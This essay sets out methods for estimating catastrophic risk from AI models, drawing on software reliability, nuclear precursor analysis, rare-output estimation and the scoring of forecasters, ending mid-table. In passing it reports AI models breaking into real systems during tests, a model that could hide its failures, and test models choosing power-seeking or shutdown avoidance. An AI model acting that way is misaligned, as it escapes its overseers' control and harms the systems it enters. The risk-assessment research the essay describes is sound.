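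Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview posed more risk than any of its earlier models, even though it seemed to be the best aligned. This is possible because risk is the chance that a model attempts something harmful multiplied by the chance that the attempt succeeds. If a new model is half as likely to try and four times as likely to succeed, the risk doubles. A history without catastrophe is mostly evidence of how often models try. Anthropic also concluded that safeguards have to improve faster as models become more capable, and that success is "far from guaranteed".

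### A new version that is probably no worse

Engineers used the record of past products to predict how new ones would do long before AI chatbots existed. Littlewood and Strigini considered a development method that has produced *n* successful products and no failures. If each product has the same unknown chance of success, and the engineer starts with no idea what it is, the probability that the next product succeeds is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes, that probability is 11/12, so the chance of failure is about 8%.

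They thought even this was probably too optimistic, because it treats the products as equally similar, and nobody had a convincing measure of how similar two programs are. Bridge builders can rely on a slightly heavier load causing only slightly more strain, but software can fail because of one unusual combination of events, so a small change may matter a great deal. Even a repair can introduce a worse fault than the one it fixes.

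Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, asked how much an old system's record should count as evidence about a replacement that is probably, but not certainly, at least as good. They used conservative Bayesian inference. In ordinary Bayesian inference, assessors start with a complete probability distribution over the possible failure rates, which few people can justify, and update it as evidence comes in. In the conservative version, they state only what they can defend, such as an 80% chance that the system fails less than once in 1,000 uses. They then use whichever distribution gives the worst result among all those that fit the statement.

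If the old system fails with known probability *p*, and the engineer has confidence *q* that the new one is no worse, the highest expected failure probability for the new system is

*q* × *p* + (1 − *q*) × 1.

The last term is 1 because the engineer has said nothing to rule out a new system that fails every time. With *p* = 0.1% and *q* = 90%, the result is 10.1%, about a hundred times the old figure.

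An AI developer could improve on this by defending a limit on how bad the new model might be. Imagine that the old model had a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and that even a worse successor would have at most a 5% chance. The 1 in the formula then becomes 5%:

| Confidence that the new model is no worse (*q*) | Highest expected risk per year | Share of it that comes from the doubt | After ten clean years |
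|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.59% | 85% | 0.41% |
| 99% | 0.15% | 34% | 0.13% |
| 99.9% | 0.105% | 5% | 0.103% |

In the first row, most of the risk comes from the one-in-ten chance that the new model is worse, so a more precise estimate of the old model's risk would hardly help. Waiting wouldn't help much either, because ten years without a catastrophe would reduce the risk by less than a third, and companies replace their best models within months. Raising *q* from 90% to 99% would reduce the risk by three quarters, but the evidence for that has to come from studying the new model.

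Tests without failures are more useful when engineers can try a system thousands of times. Littlewood and colleagues considered an engineer who is 90% sure that a new system is no worse than the old one, and 99% sure that the old one fails at most once in 1,000 uses. The highest expected failure rate consistent with those beliefs is 11% before any tests, 0.5% after ten tests without failures and 0.104% after 1,000. It never drops below 0.1%, however many more tests the system passes.

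The figure can go lower if the engineer has some confidence that the old system has no faults at all. With 50% confidence, 10,000 clean tests reduce it to about 0.004%. Anthropic's continuity argument is closer to a claim that there are no faults than to a claim about rates. A model with no harmful goals will not deliberately pursue one, however many opportunities it gets. But this claim covers only deliberate sabotage, and the Mythos 5 incidents show that a model can also do harm through recklessness.

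Littlewood and colleagues also warn against starting with the old system's distribution of failure rates and updating it on the new system's tests. This looks cautious when an engineer is certain that the new system is better, but it can give too optimistic an estimate. Suppose the old system was equally likely to be good, failing once in 1,000 uses, or bad, failing half the time. If the same were true of the new system, ten clean tests would practically rule out the bad case and leave an expected failure rate of 0.15%. But if the designers had improved the bad case so that it fails only one time in ten, it would pass ten tests 35% of the time, and the expected failure rate after ten clean tests would be 2.7%. The new system is better, but the same clean tests are less reassuring because its faults are harder to find. Testers face the same problem with an AI model that misbehaves less often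 than its predecessor.

### Backup claims and gradual release

In a talk, Strigini (2025) calculated how much a small doubt matters. If engineers are 90% sure that a system's chance of an accident is one in ten million, but it is one in 100 if they are wrong, the overall chance is about one in 1,000. He suggested that engineers look for "backup claims", which would still hold if the main claim were wrong. If they could show that the chance would be at most one in 10,000 even then, the overall chance would drop to about one in 100,000. For an AI developer, the main claim might be that a model has no harmful goals, and the backup claim that monitoring would stop a model that had them. The developer would need separate evidence for the backup claim, because the model's good behaviour cannot show that the monitoring would work.

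Even a thorough assessment before a system goes into operation may be wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, give the Boeing 737 MAX airliner and the Fukushima nuclear plant as examples. One response is to use a new system on a small scale at first and expand its use as its record of safe operation grows. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, worked out the mathematics of doing this while keeping the risk acceptable at each stage.

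A simplified example shows why it can work. Engineers are 90% sure that a new self-driving car will essentially never crash. If they are wrong, they think it will crash once in 1,000 trips.

| Trips so far without a crash | Remaining chance that the car is unsafe | Chance of a crash if the engineers now double the total |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.1% | 0.9% |
| 1,000 | 3.9% | 2.5% |
| 5,000 | 0.07% | 0.07% |

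Without the initial 90% confidence, the chance of a crash before the crash-free record doubled would always be 50%. Most of the final confidence comes from that initial 90%, and experience then removes the remaining doubt.

AI developers also release models gradually. Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally, then gave it to a small group of customers. But the calculation assumes that the car on trip 5,000 is the same as the car on trip 1. A new AI model starts with little record of use, plus whatever confidence its developer can justify carrying over from earlier models. Car makers have the same problem when they update their software. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* describes recent work (2026) that combines evidence of safe operation before an update with confidence that the update is an improvement, which helps when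 there is little data from after the update.

### "Similarly safe or safer" models in the EU

Some regulators have made carry-over a formal rule. Littlewood and colleagues mention that a company can get simplified approval for a new medical device in the United States by showing that it is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. French law requires a railway to be at least as safe after a change as it was before.

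The European Union has a version for AI. Its *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in July 2025, is a voluntary code that developers can follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under the code, a developer can treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model with regard to a particular risk. It can use as the reference a model that has been through the full risk assessment with an acceptable result, provided that it knows the model well and has no good reason to doubt that result. The new model then has to meet three conditions:

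- The developer foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference on relevant quick tests of ability, apart from negligible differences or minor gains that don't materially raise the risk.
- The developer knows of no difference in design, behaviour, access to tools or safeguards that would be likely to raise the risk.

A developer whose model qualifies is excused from some of the code's requirements, including having independent outsiders evaluate the model for that risk.

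These conditions resemble those in Anthropic's continuity argument, but the second is stricter. Anthropic argued from Opus 4.5 to a somewhat more capable model, and the code mostly rules out such an inference. A company's newest and strongest model will therefore rarely qualify, and the rule will mainly help with smaller models and minor updates. That seems right, since an older model's record is least informative about abilities it did not have.

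The rule has weaknesses. Two models may get the same score on a saturated test even if one is much more capable. The third condition depends on what the developer knows, so a developer that looks less closely will find fewer differences. Once a model qualifies, the developer can act as if *q* were 100%. In the example above, if its real confidence were 90%, the highest expected risk would be about six times the old model's.

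Small uncertainties also add up if the case for each model's safety rests on its predecessor's safety. If each new model has a 2% chance of being materially worse than the last, the chance that this happens at least once in ten steps is 18%. The code limits such chains by saying that a reference model should have had its own full assessment. Anthropic's reasoning about Claude Opus 5 relied on its rating of Fable 5 and included no such limit.

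### Precursors

Nuclear regulators cannot wait for meltdowns to learn about risk either, so they study precursors, the lesser failures or near misses that must occur, or usually occur, before a catastrophe. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and the operators, misled by their instruments, cut off emergency cooling water but recovered in time. Eighteen months later a very similar sequence melted part of the reactor core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

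The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has run a precursor programme since 1979. For each serious event at a plant, its staff estimate the probability that the event would have gone on to damage the core. An event counts as a precursor if that probability is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in 1,000. In 2002, workers found that acid had eaten a deep hole in the lid of the reactor vessel at Davis-Besse. The commission put the chance of core damage at about six in 1,000. Adding up such probabilities gives an estimate of the risk even in years without a meltdown.

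A history without catastrophe is far more informative if it also contains no precursors. Suppose one precursor in 100 turns into a catastrophe, and no catastrophe happens without a precursor. Ten releases without a catastrophe put the upper bound on the risk of catastrophe at 26% per release, but the bound falls to 0.26% if those releases also had no precursors.

Both assumptions are questionable for AI. Anthropic's view that a dangerous model would first produce intermediate failures is a version of the second assumption, and in April the company limited this view to models no more capable than Opus 4.6. A more capable model might hide its failures, or might fail badly the first time it gets the opportunity. People also have to notice the intermediate failures, which took months in Anthropic's case.

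The record now contains events that look like precursors, including the four cases of Anthropic's models getting into real systems during tests. Estimating risk from those four requires knowing the chance that each would have led to a catastrophe. The chances add up to 0.4% if each is one in 1,000, and to 8% if each is one in 50. Nuclear engineers can calculate such chances from plant designs and long records of pump and valve failures. Littlewood and Strigini caution that these calculations work less well for mistakes in the design itself, because the engineers' model of the system comes from the same design. AI developers have neither long failure records nor a comparable design.

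A developer can still forecast the number of precursors to catastrophe and have the forecast scored. For example, it could predict a 30% chance of more than two unauthorised intrusions by its models in the next six months, and publish its estimate of how dangerous each intrusion was. Outsiders would then have a few cases a year to check instead of none.

### From a thousand queries to a million

Developers can also try to estimate the rate of a rare failure from tests, before it happens. OpenAI's deployment simulation works only for fairly common failures. Wu and Hilton began work on rarer ones in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), and others have since extended the idea to harmful answers.

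A model's answers are partly random, so it may refuse a dangerous request 9,999 times and comply once. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the chance that a query produces the bad behaviour its elicitation probability. They forecast the highest elicitation probability to expect when the model receives many more queries than it did in testing, because the few queries with the highest probabilities often create most of the danger.

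They do this with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. They convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score, −ln(−ln *p*), and rank the queries by score. If the top of the ranking has a common shape called a Gumbel tail, the highest score rises linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it.

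With invented numbers, the worst of 100 queries might succeed once in a million attempts, and the worst of 1,000 once in 10,000. On a Gumbel tail the exponent shrinks by the same proportion with each tenfold increase, in this case from 6 to 4 and then by a third each time:

| Number of queries | Forecast success rate of the worst query |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% (measured) |
| 1,000 | 0.01% (measured) |
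| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% |

A tester who sent each of the 1,000 queries once would almost certainly see no failures, and might conclude that the model was safe.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. Over all the settings they tried, the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. Underestimates are the more dangerous error here, and the method made them 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that extrapolates from average queries.

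Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful answer, which takes little compute but leaves out every other way of saying the same thing. A smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku sampled whole answers and checked them for a key word, and the average error was a factor of about 1.5. Other experiments forecast how often Claude would choose to seek power or avoid shutdown in multiple-choice questions. The errors were again fairly small, though a model's choices there may not match what it does in real work.

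The method assumes that future queries come from the same source as the test queries. Jones and colleagues point out that attackers adapt and that people put more capable models to new uses, and both happen when a new model comes out. The forecasts also depend on only ten test queries and assume that the tail keeps its shape far beyond the data. The largest deployments in their experiments were at most about 1,000 times the size of the test, while popular models receive billions of queries a day.

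### Estimating one rare answer

Jones and colleagues' method starts from elicitation probabilities, and measuring a probability of one in 10,000 by sampling the model directly takes tens of thousands of answers per query. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) use importance sampling to reduce the number of answers needed. They make an unsafe copy of the model by adding a signal to its internal activity that weakens its tendency to refuse. They then collect answers from the copy and weight each one by its probability under the real model divided by its probability under the copy.

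In the simplest case, the copy gives a harmful answer one time in ten and the real model gives the same answer one time in 10,000. Among 500 answers from the copy, about 50 are harmful, and each gets a weight of 1/1,000, the ratio of the two rates. The estimate is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or one in 10,000, although 500 answers from the real model would probably have included no harmful ones. In experiments, the method matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

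They also used brute force to show how much a single test can miss. They put 313 harmful questions to five small open models, without any jailbreak:

| Model | Questions with a harmful answer on one try | Questions with at least one in 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

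Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 rephrasings of a question about spreading xenophobia. Phi-4's chance of giving a harmful answer rose from about one in a million for the original to 19% for the worst rephrasing. An estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to how a model will answer people who ask the same thing in their own words.

Estimates for many questions can be more informative. The researchers divided 7,725 rephrased questions at random and used 30% of them to forecast the worst results among the rest, and the forecasts were close. But there were 25 versions of each question, so nearly every question in the second group had another version in the first, whereas real users would ask about things that neither group covered.

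Importance sampling can also go wrong without any warning. If the real model can fail in a way that the unsafe copy almost never does, the samples will usually miss that failure and the estimate will be too low. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this under-coverage. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) instead sample only from the real model and keep shifting effort towards unfinished answers that seem to be leading to a failure.

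Angell and colleagues tested small models that answer once without reasoning first, and they used an AI judge to decide which answers were harmful. Outsiders can't use their method on most leading models because it requires access to their internals. All of these methods also assess only the model's output, and the chance that a model explains how to make a weapon is only one factor in the chance that somebody makes one.

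Still, the developer makes these forecasts by testing the new model itself, so they do not have to rely on an earlier model's history. Results after release can also show publicly that a forecast was wrong. Jones and colleagues could not check a forecast for a billion queries because generating that many would have cost too much. But a developer receives that many within days of a release, so it could publish its forecast on the first day and count the failures it finds by the end of the month.

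## How forecasting research judges predictors that change

Economists also have to judge forecasters who keep revising their models as the economy changes. Economists and statisticians have found several ways to do this, but each has its own requirements.

### The prequential principle

In 1984 the statistician Philip Dawid proposed judging forecasters only on the forecasts they issued and the outcomes that followed. He called this "prequential", from "predictive" and "sequential".

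*Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (Choe and Ramdas, 2023) describes the comparison as a game. In each round, two forecasters each state a probability, a player called Reality sets the true probability, and the outcome occurs. A statistician outside the game sees only the forecasts and the outcomes. The forecasters may use any information, copy each other or change their methods halfway through. The true probability may change from round to round, even in response to the forecasts.

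This suits AI developers, because nobody has to know how a company arrived at a number or whether the same people produced the last one. But the principle ignores what a forecaster would have said in other circumstances, so it still penalises a developer whose warning led to filters that prevented an attack. And a company that publishes no forecasts about cyberattacks has no record on them to judge.

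### Judging the method instead of the model

Economists often compare two forecasters with a test that Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published in 1995. It measures which forecaster was more accurate on average and assumes that the process behind the errors is stationary. In *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability* (2006), Giacomini and White ask whether anyone can predict which forecast will be more accurate at a future date.

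The two questions can have different answers. In this invented example, a developer has forecast failures in two ways, by repeating the previous model's rates and by running a simulation:

| Kind of release | Releases | Brier score, previous rates | Brier score, simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor update | 20 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Major new model | 20 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| All | 40 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

On average the two are equally good. But the developer knows before each release whether it is minor or major, so it can use the previous rates for minor updates and the simulation for major ones, which brings the average down to 0.11. Giacomini and White's hypothesis of equal ability is

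E[error of A − error of B | what is known today] = 0,

and in the example it is false. They propose a decision rule with two steps. The forecaster tests whether current information predicts the difference in errors and, if it does, picks whichever method has the lower predicted error next time.

Giacomini and White also changed what the test evaluates. An earlier version of their paper (2003) defines a "forecasting method" as the model together with the way the forecaster estimates it and the choice of data. A forecaster can replace the model every month and still be using the same method. For an AI developer, the method could be "have the new model answer last month's conversations and count the failures". Its record would carry over from one release to the next unless the developer rebuilt the simulation, as OpenAI did between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6.

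Judging whole methods can favour simple ones. If a forecaster has too little data to estimate a model's many parameters, the model may forecast badly even if it describes the economy correctly, and a cruder model with fewer parameters may do better. The same is probably true for developers with data from three or four releases.

Giacomini and White wanted a test that still works when the world changes or when the way people measure it changes. Statistical agencies redefine variables, change which firms they measure, lose funding and replace their directors. AI developers' evaluation suites go through most of the same kinds of changes. The test allows for all of this, but Choe and Ramdas point out that it limits how much past data each forecast may use and assumes that events far apart in time are nearly independent. A long series of risk ratings, each relying on the one before, may not meet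 that condition.

The test also needs many forecasts. Giacomini and White illustrated it by forecasting eight American economic variables from monthly data on 146 series. For the four price indexes, three sophisticated methods did no better than a simple forecast from the index's own past, much as OpenAI's simulation did not beat the previous rates overall. For the four measures of real activity, one of the three methods, Bayesian shrinkage, seemed best.

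Economists have used the test widely, but *Can Two Forecasts Have the Same Conditional Expected Accuracy?* argues that its hypothesis of equal ability cannot be true when forecasters estimate their models from a moving window of recent data, which is the case the test was built for. If so, we learn little by rejecting that hypothesis. The decision rule is easier to defend, because a forecaster can check whether following it reduces later errors.

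### Noticing that a method has stopped working

A developer with no competitor to compare itself with can still compare its present accuracy with its past accuracy. *Detecting and Predicting Forecast Breakdowns* (Giacomini and Rossi, 2009) defines a forecast breakdown as a model doing significantly worse on new data than on the data used to fit it.

Suppose a developer tunes its forecasting method on old releases until the average squared error is 0.04, but the average on the next 30 forecasts is 0.10. Some gap is normal because tuning always fits some of the random noise in the old data. The test checks whether a gap of 0.06 is too large to be due to chance. Giacomini and Rossi show that the main cause of forecast breakdowns is instability in the process that produces the outcomes, and that their framework can also predict future breakdowns. To use the test, outsiders would need to know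 how well the method fitted the old releases, and developers seldom publish that information.

The same economists later developed a test for changes in relative performance. It calculates the difference between two forecasters' errors over a moving window, such as the latest 20 forecasts, and checks whether that difference is ever further from zero than would be likely by chance. If one forecaster is better by 0.05 for the first 50 forecasts and worse by 0.05 for the next 50, the overall average difference is zero, so a test of the average would miss the change. The moving-window test can detect it if the errors are not too noisy.

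### How wide the interval stays

Choe and Ramdas assume much less. Their method estimates the average difference between two forecasters' scores so far, without requiring stationarity or a theory of how the forecasts or outcomes arise. It does require bounded scores, such as Brier scores. Because logarithmic scores are unbounded, the researchers offer a rescaled version for them.

The result is a confidence sequence, a series of intervals with one computed after each forecast. In a 95% sequence, there is at least a 95% chance that every interval contains the true average at that point. For an ordinary 95% interval, this guarantee holds only at a single sample size chosen in advance. Someone who recalculates an ordinary interval after every forecast, and stops as soon as it excludes zero, can wrongly conclude that two equally good forecasters differ. A company that chose when to publish its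 record could make this mistake.

The reasoning behind the intervals comes from gambling. A gambler who starts with $1 and plays only fair games has at most a one in 20 chance of ever holding $20. For each possible value of the average difference, the statistician imagines a gambler betting against it. If the value is right, the bets are fair at best, so reaching $20 is strong evidence that the value is wrong. The interval contains every value whose gambler has never reached $20.

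For Brier scores, one simple version of the interval after *t* forecasts is

average difference ± √[(*t* + 1) × ln((*t* + 1) / 0.0025)] / *t*.

After ten forecasts, the square root is √(11 × ln 4,400), or 9.6, and dividing by 10 gives ±0.96. The table also shows a comparable interval for someone who looks only once:

| Forecasts | Looking only once | Looking after every forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | ±0.86 | ±0.96 |
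| 100 | ±0.27 | ±0.33 |
| 1,000 | ±0.09 | ±0.11 |

The difference between two Brier scores must lie between −1 and 1, and after ten forecasts the interval still covers almost all of that range. Tom, the imaginary rain forecaster, beat Ruth by 0.128 over ten days. If he kept that lead, the interval would first exclude zero after about 780 days.

Choe and Ramdas's main method gives narrower intervals when the differences between scores vary little, but it can still need many forecasts to tell similar forecasters apart. They compared the website FiveThirtyEight with Las Vegas betting odds on 25,165 baseball games played from 2010 to 2019. It took about 10,000 games for the interval to consistently favor the betting odds, and a developer that issues ten risk verdicts a year would need about a thousand years to collect that many.

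Their paper also lists forecasts for the seven games of the 2019 World Series, which show how misleading a short record can be. The average Brier scores, worked out from those forecasts, are:

| Forecaster | Brier score over seven games |
|---|---|
| Someone who always says 50% | 0.250 |
| An imaginary fan of the winning team | 0.274 |
| Las Vegas odds | 0.295 |
| FiveThirtyEight | 0.302 |

The professional forecasters ranked last over seven baseball games, behind a fan who gave the Washington Nationals at least a 60% chance of winning each one. Seven results from predictions about AI models would be no better a basis for ranking developers.

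A confidence sequence also describes only past performance. It assumes nothing about how the forecasters or the world will change, so it can't show that the forecaster who has done better so far will do better on the next model. Some statisticians test a stronger claim, that one forecaster is no better than the other at any time. Choe and Ramdas explain that rejecting this claim can mislead, because a forecaster who is slightly better every Sunday and much worse on the other six days would refute it, although nobody should prefer that forecaster.

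### Combining forecasters as new ones arrive

Instead of picking the best forecaster, a developer can combine several and adjust their weights as results come in. In this branch of research an "expert" is any forecasting rule, human or automatic. After each result, every expert's weight shrinks according to its error:

new weight = old weight × exp(−*η* × error),

where *η* sets how fast the weights react. The combined forecast is the weighted average of the experts' forecasts.

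Researchers measure success by regret, the combined forecaster's total error minus the total error of the best expert in hindsight. When the world changes, the best expert may change too, so a measure called tracking regret compares the combined forecaster with the best sequence of experts, such as one expert for the first six releases and another for the rest.

The simple rule is slow to shift weight to a method that has become more accurate. Suppose an old method has a squared error of 0.04 in each of ten rounds and a new one has 0.64. With *η* = 2, the new method's weight drops to about six in a million. If the two methods then swap errors, the new one needs another ten rounds to get back to half the weight.

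Mark Herbster and Manfred Warmuth solved this problem in the 1990s with the "fixed shares" algorithm. After each round, it takes a small part of the total weight and divides it equally among all the experts. If that part is 10%, the new method in the example still has 7% of the weight after ten bad rounds. When conditions change, it regains half the weight within two rounds and has about 74% after three.

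Herbster and Warmuth's algorithm starts with all its experts, but nobody in 2024 could have included an assessment method invented in 2026. Shalizi, Klinkner and colleagues (2011), in *Adapting to Non-stationarity with Growing Expert Ensembles*, add a new expert at regular intervals. Each new expert starts with only recent data, while the oldest uses all the data since the beginning. The oldest expert should do well if the world has been stable, and the youngest should do well if it has just changed. New experts have no record, so someone must choose their initial weight. Shalizi and colleagues give them a small share of the weight and call the choice an important issue.

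They tried the method on the growth of the American economy from 1947 to 2010, adding an expert every four years, and the combined forecast did quite well. The mathematical guarantee is much weaker. With 252 rounds and up to 15 switches, it allows a total regret of about 111, or 0.44 per round, on a scale where the largest possible error is 1. On yes-or-no questions, always saying 50% guarantees a squared error of 0.25. Sharper guarantees exist for squared errors, but they also need many rounds to be useful.

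Regret can also be low because the experts are bad. If every method a developer uses misses the same danger, the combination can match the best of them and miss it too. Shalizi and colleagues doubt that anyone could guarantee low future errors when the world can change arbitrarily. Such a guarantee, they write, "would be tantamount to solving the problem of induction".

### Letting old results fade

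Anyone keeping a track record can also give old results less weight. With a discount of *λ* per release, the latest result has a weight of 1, the one before has *λ*, the one before that *λ*², and so on. However long the record gets, the total weight never exceeds

1 + *λ* + *λ*² + … = 1 / (1 − *λ*).

With *λ* = 0.8, the limit is five releases' worth of evidence. Ten releases add up to 4.5, and the next hundred could add only 0.5 more.

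| *λ* | Limit on total weight | Weight of a result from five releases ago |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 3% |
| 0.8 | 5 | 33% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 59% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 77% |

This also limits how much a good record can help a company. In the earlier example of partial pooling, a lab's own record counted as much as the group's once it had 12 scored predictions. With one prediction per release and *λ* = 0.8, the lab's discounted count of predictions never exceeds five, so its own record can never have more than 5/17, or 29%, of the weight, and the rest goes to other labs' records.

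*Tracking Changing Probabilities via Dynamic Learners* (Madani, 2024) studies the same trade-off in programs that predict a changing stream of items. Forgetting old data faster lets a program adapt sooner but makes its estimates noisier. Madani's best method keeps a separate forgetting rate for each item, raising it after a change and lowering it as the estimate settles. A scorer could similarly discount old forecasts about jailbreaks quickly, since attackers keep inventing new jailbreaks, and discount forecasts about physical security more slowly.

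Discounting by release means that old mistakes lose weight faster for companies that release models more often. Anthropic published five system cards in the five months to September 2026. With *λ* = 0.8, a bad forecast in the first would have had only 41% of its weight by the fifth. A bad forecast from a competitor that released one model in that time would still have its full weight. Discounting by calendar time would remove this advantage, although a year-old result may then count too much if a company has replaced its models three times since.

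### Calibration without knowledge

Checking only whether a forecaster is calibrated does not avoid these difficulties. In 1998 Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that a forecaster can become calibrated in the long run on any sequence of events without knowing anything about what causes them.

The forecaster needs only a record of past forecasts and some random numbers. Suppose it can forecast 0%, 10% and so on up to 100%, and it tracks how often rain followed each value. If it has rained after exactly 30% of the 30% forecasts, the forecaster can give 30% again. If no value matches its record this way, the forecaster looks for two neighbouring values where it has rained too often after the lower one and too seldom after the higher one. Such a pair must exist, because it can't rain too seldom after a 0% forecast or too often after a 100% forecast. The forecaster then picks one of the two at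 random, with odds chosen so that the errors tend to cancel whether it rains or not.

The random choice matters because an opponent who saw each forecast before deciding the weather could make it rain whenever the forecast was below 50% and keep it dry otherwise. No forecaster could stay calibrated against that opponent.

Choe and Ramdas included a related method, defensive forecasting, among their baseball forecasters. For each of the seven World Series games, it put the Nationals' chance of winning between 49.1% and 51.6%. Such forecasts can be well calibrated but nearly useless for predicting who will win.

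A developer could repair its calibration even more simply. If it has said "80%" ten times and the event has happened only five times, it can say "80%" about 15 things that are practically certain, such as its next model beating the current one on some programming test. Once those happen, 20 of 25 events have happened, which is exactly 80%. A proper scoring rule discourages this because each of those 15 forecasts adds a squared error of 0.04 that an honest forecast of nearly 100% would have avoided. But adding easy questions still improves the developer's average score, so scorers also have to consider how hard the questions were.

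### ForecastBench

*An IRT forecasting model* uses item response theory to account for how hard the questions were, with events in place of test tasks and forecasters in place of AI models.

The largest current attempt to adjust for difficulty is ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs to compare AI forecasters with people. The AI systems it tests change every few months, as developers' models do. Every two weeks the institute asks 500 yes-or-no questions. Half are dataset questions, which a program generates from sources such as economic statistics and share prices. The other half are market questions, which come from forecasting platforms where people bet on events or estimate their chances.

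Systems released a year apart answer different questions. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, explain how they adjust the Brier scores. For dataset questions, they use a statistical model that treats each score as the sum of a forecaster effect and a question effect. A forecaster who answered both sets of questions can then link two who share none. With invented numbers:

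| | 2024 questions | 2026 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Human forecasters | 0.09 | – |
| Older AI model | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| New AI model | – | 0.14 |

The older model's error rose by 0.06 on the 2026 questions, so they were probably harder by that much. Subtracting 0.06 from the new model's error of 0.14 gives 0.08, slightly better than the humans' 0.09.

The adjustment assumes that the older model was equally good in both years. If outdated knowledge caused 0.02 of the rise in its score in 2026, the new model's adjusted score is 0.10 and the humans win. ForecastBench reduces this danger by excluding models from the difficulty estimates more than a year after their training data ends. It also waits 50 days before ranking a new system, because earlier scores are unreliable.

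For market questions on the main leaderboard, difficulty is the squared error of the market's probability. Superforecasters answered their questions once, in July 2024. *The Copier Line*, by the pseudonymous Dominus (2026), reports that on the 57 market questions that have resolved, the superforecasters' Brier score is 0.0830 and the market's is 0.1003, so the superforecasters' adjusted score is −0.0173. In the institute's simulations, difficulty-adjusted scores correlated at 0.91 with forecasters' true ranking, compared with 0.64 for ordinary Brier scores.

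### AI forecasters catch up

In October 2025, superforecasters had an adjusted Brier score of 0.081 and the best AI, GPT-4.5, had 0.101. Bastani and colleagues projected that AI would catch up in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. In March 2026, Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds moved the projected date to spring 2027 in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*. In July 2026, earlier than either projected date, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above superforecasters on market questions.

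The p-value for Cassi's system was 0.41, so a gap like the observed one would be common if the two were equally accurate, though this doesn't prove that they are. The institute warns that it last collected human forecasts in 2024 and that the comparison becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in how they compare with AI, but it makes some fair points. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* notes that the superforecasters answered many questions under time pressure and did not work in teams, where they do best. AI developers have had two years to study the types of question. Four Google DeepMind models were ahead of the superforecasters on an early leaderboard in March, but only one still was a month later, after more questions had resolved. In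 July, the company's *Not So Fast* argued that another one-off round with humans would also go out of date.

Dominus found that the published scores also drift. ForecastBench now converts its results to a Brier Index from 0% to 100%, calculated as (1 − √Brier score) × 100%. From April to August 2026, the superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6, although none of their forecasts had changed and their adjusted score was still −0.0173. The index fell because ForecastBench adds the average difficulty of all the market questions to the adjusted score before converting it, and that average had risen by 37%. The superforecasters' April index therefore can't be compared directly with an AI's August index.

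The index is also not a proper score, because for a single question it amounts to the unsquared gap between forecast and outcome. Kučinskas and colleagues had written that it was strictly proper, like the Brier score. When a reader pointed out the mistake, the Forecasting Research Institute acknowledged it and explained that it does not affect the rankings, which depend on the underlying Brier scores.

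A good score may also reflect little of the forecaster's own skill. Most of the AI systems see the market's probability before they answer, and GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated with it at 0.994. Dominus compared 527 entries with the market probability that ForecastBench had supplied. After a correction for the number of tests, 442 did significantly worse than the market probability and none did significantly better. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating it.

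Tournaments in which everyone answers the same questions need no difficulty adjustment. Wilson (2026) reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* on 1 December that ten professional forecasters from the platform Metaculus had beaten a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question. The gap was far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). In early 2025 it had been 17.7 points. The two designs have different weaknesses, but under both, the best AI systems now perform about as well as the best people.

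Forecasters who do well on ordinary questions may not do as well on questions about AI risk. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) argues that researchers now need to learn how the success of AI forecasters declines on less traditional questions, including conditional ones. Questions about what a new model would do without its safeguards are conditional.

### Which assumptions a lab's risk assessments meet

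All of the comparisons between forecasters need repeated forecasts, resolved outcomes and a rival who forecasts the same events. The rival can be a simple formula. Developers' predictions meet these conditions to very different degrees:

| | Rates of ordinary failures | Threshold verdicts | Ratings of catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated forecasts | Yes, up to 20 per release at OpenAI | A few a year, with changing thresholds | A few a year, some based on earlier ratings |
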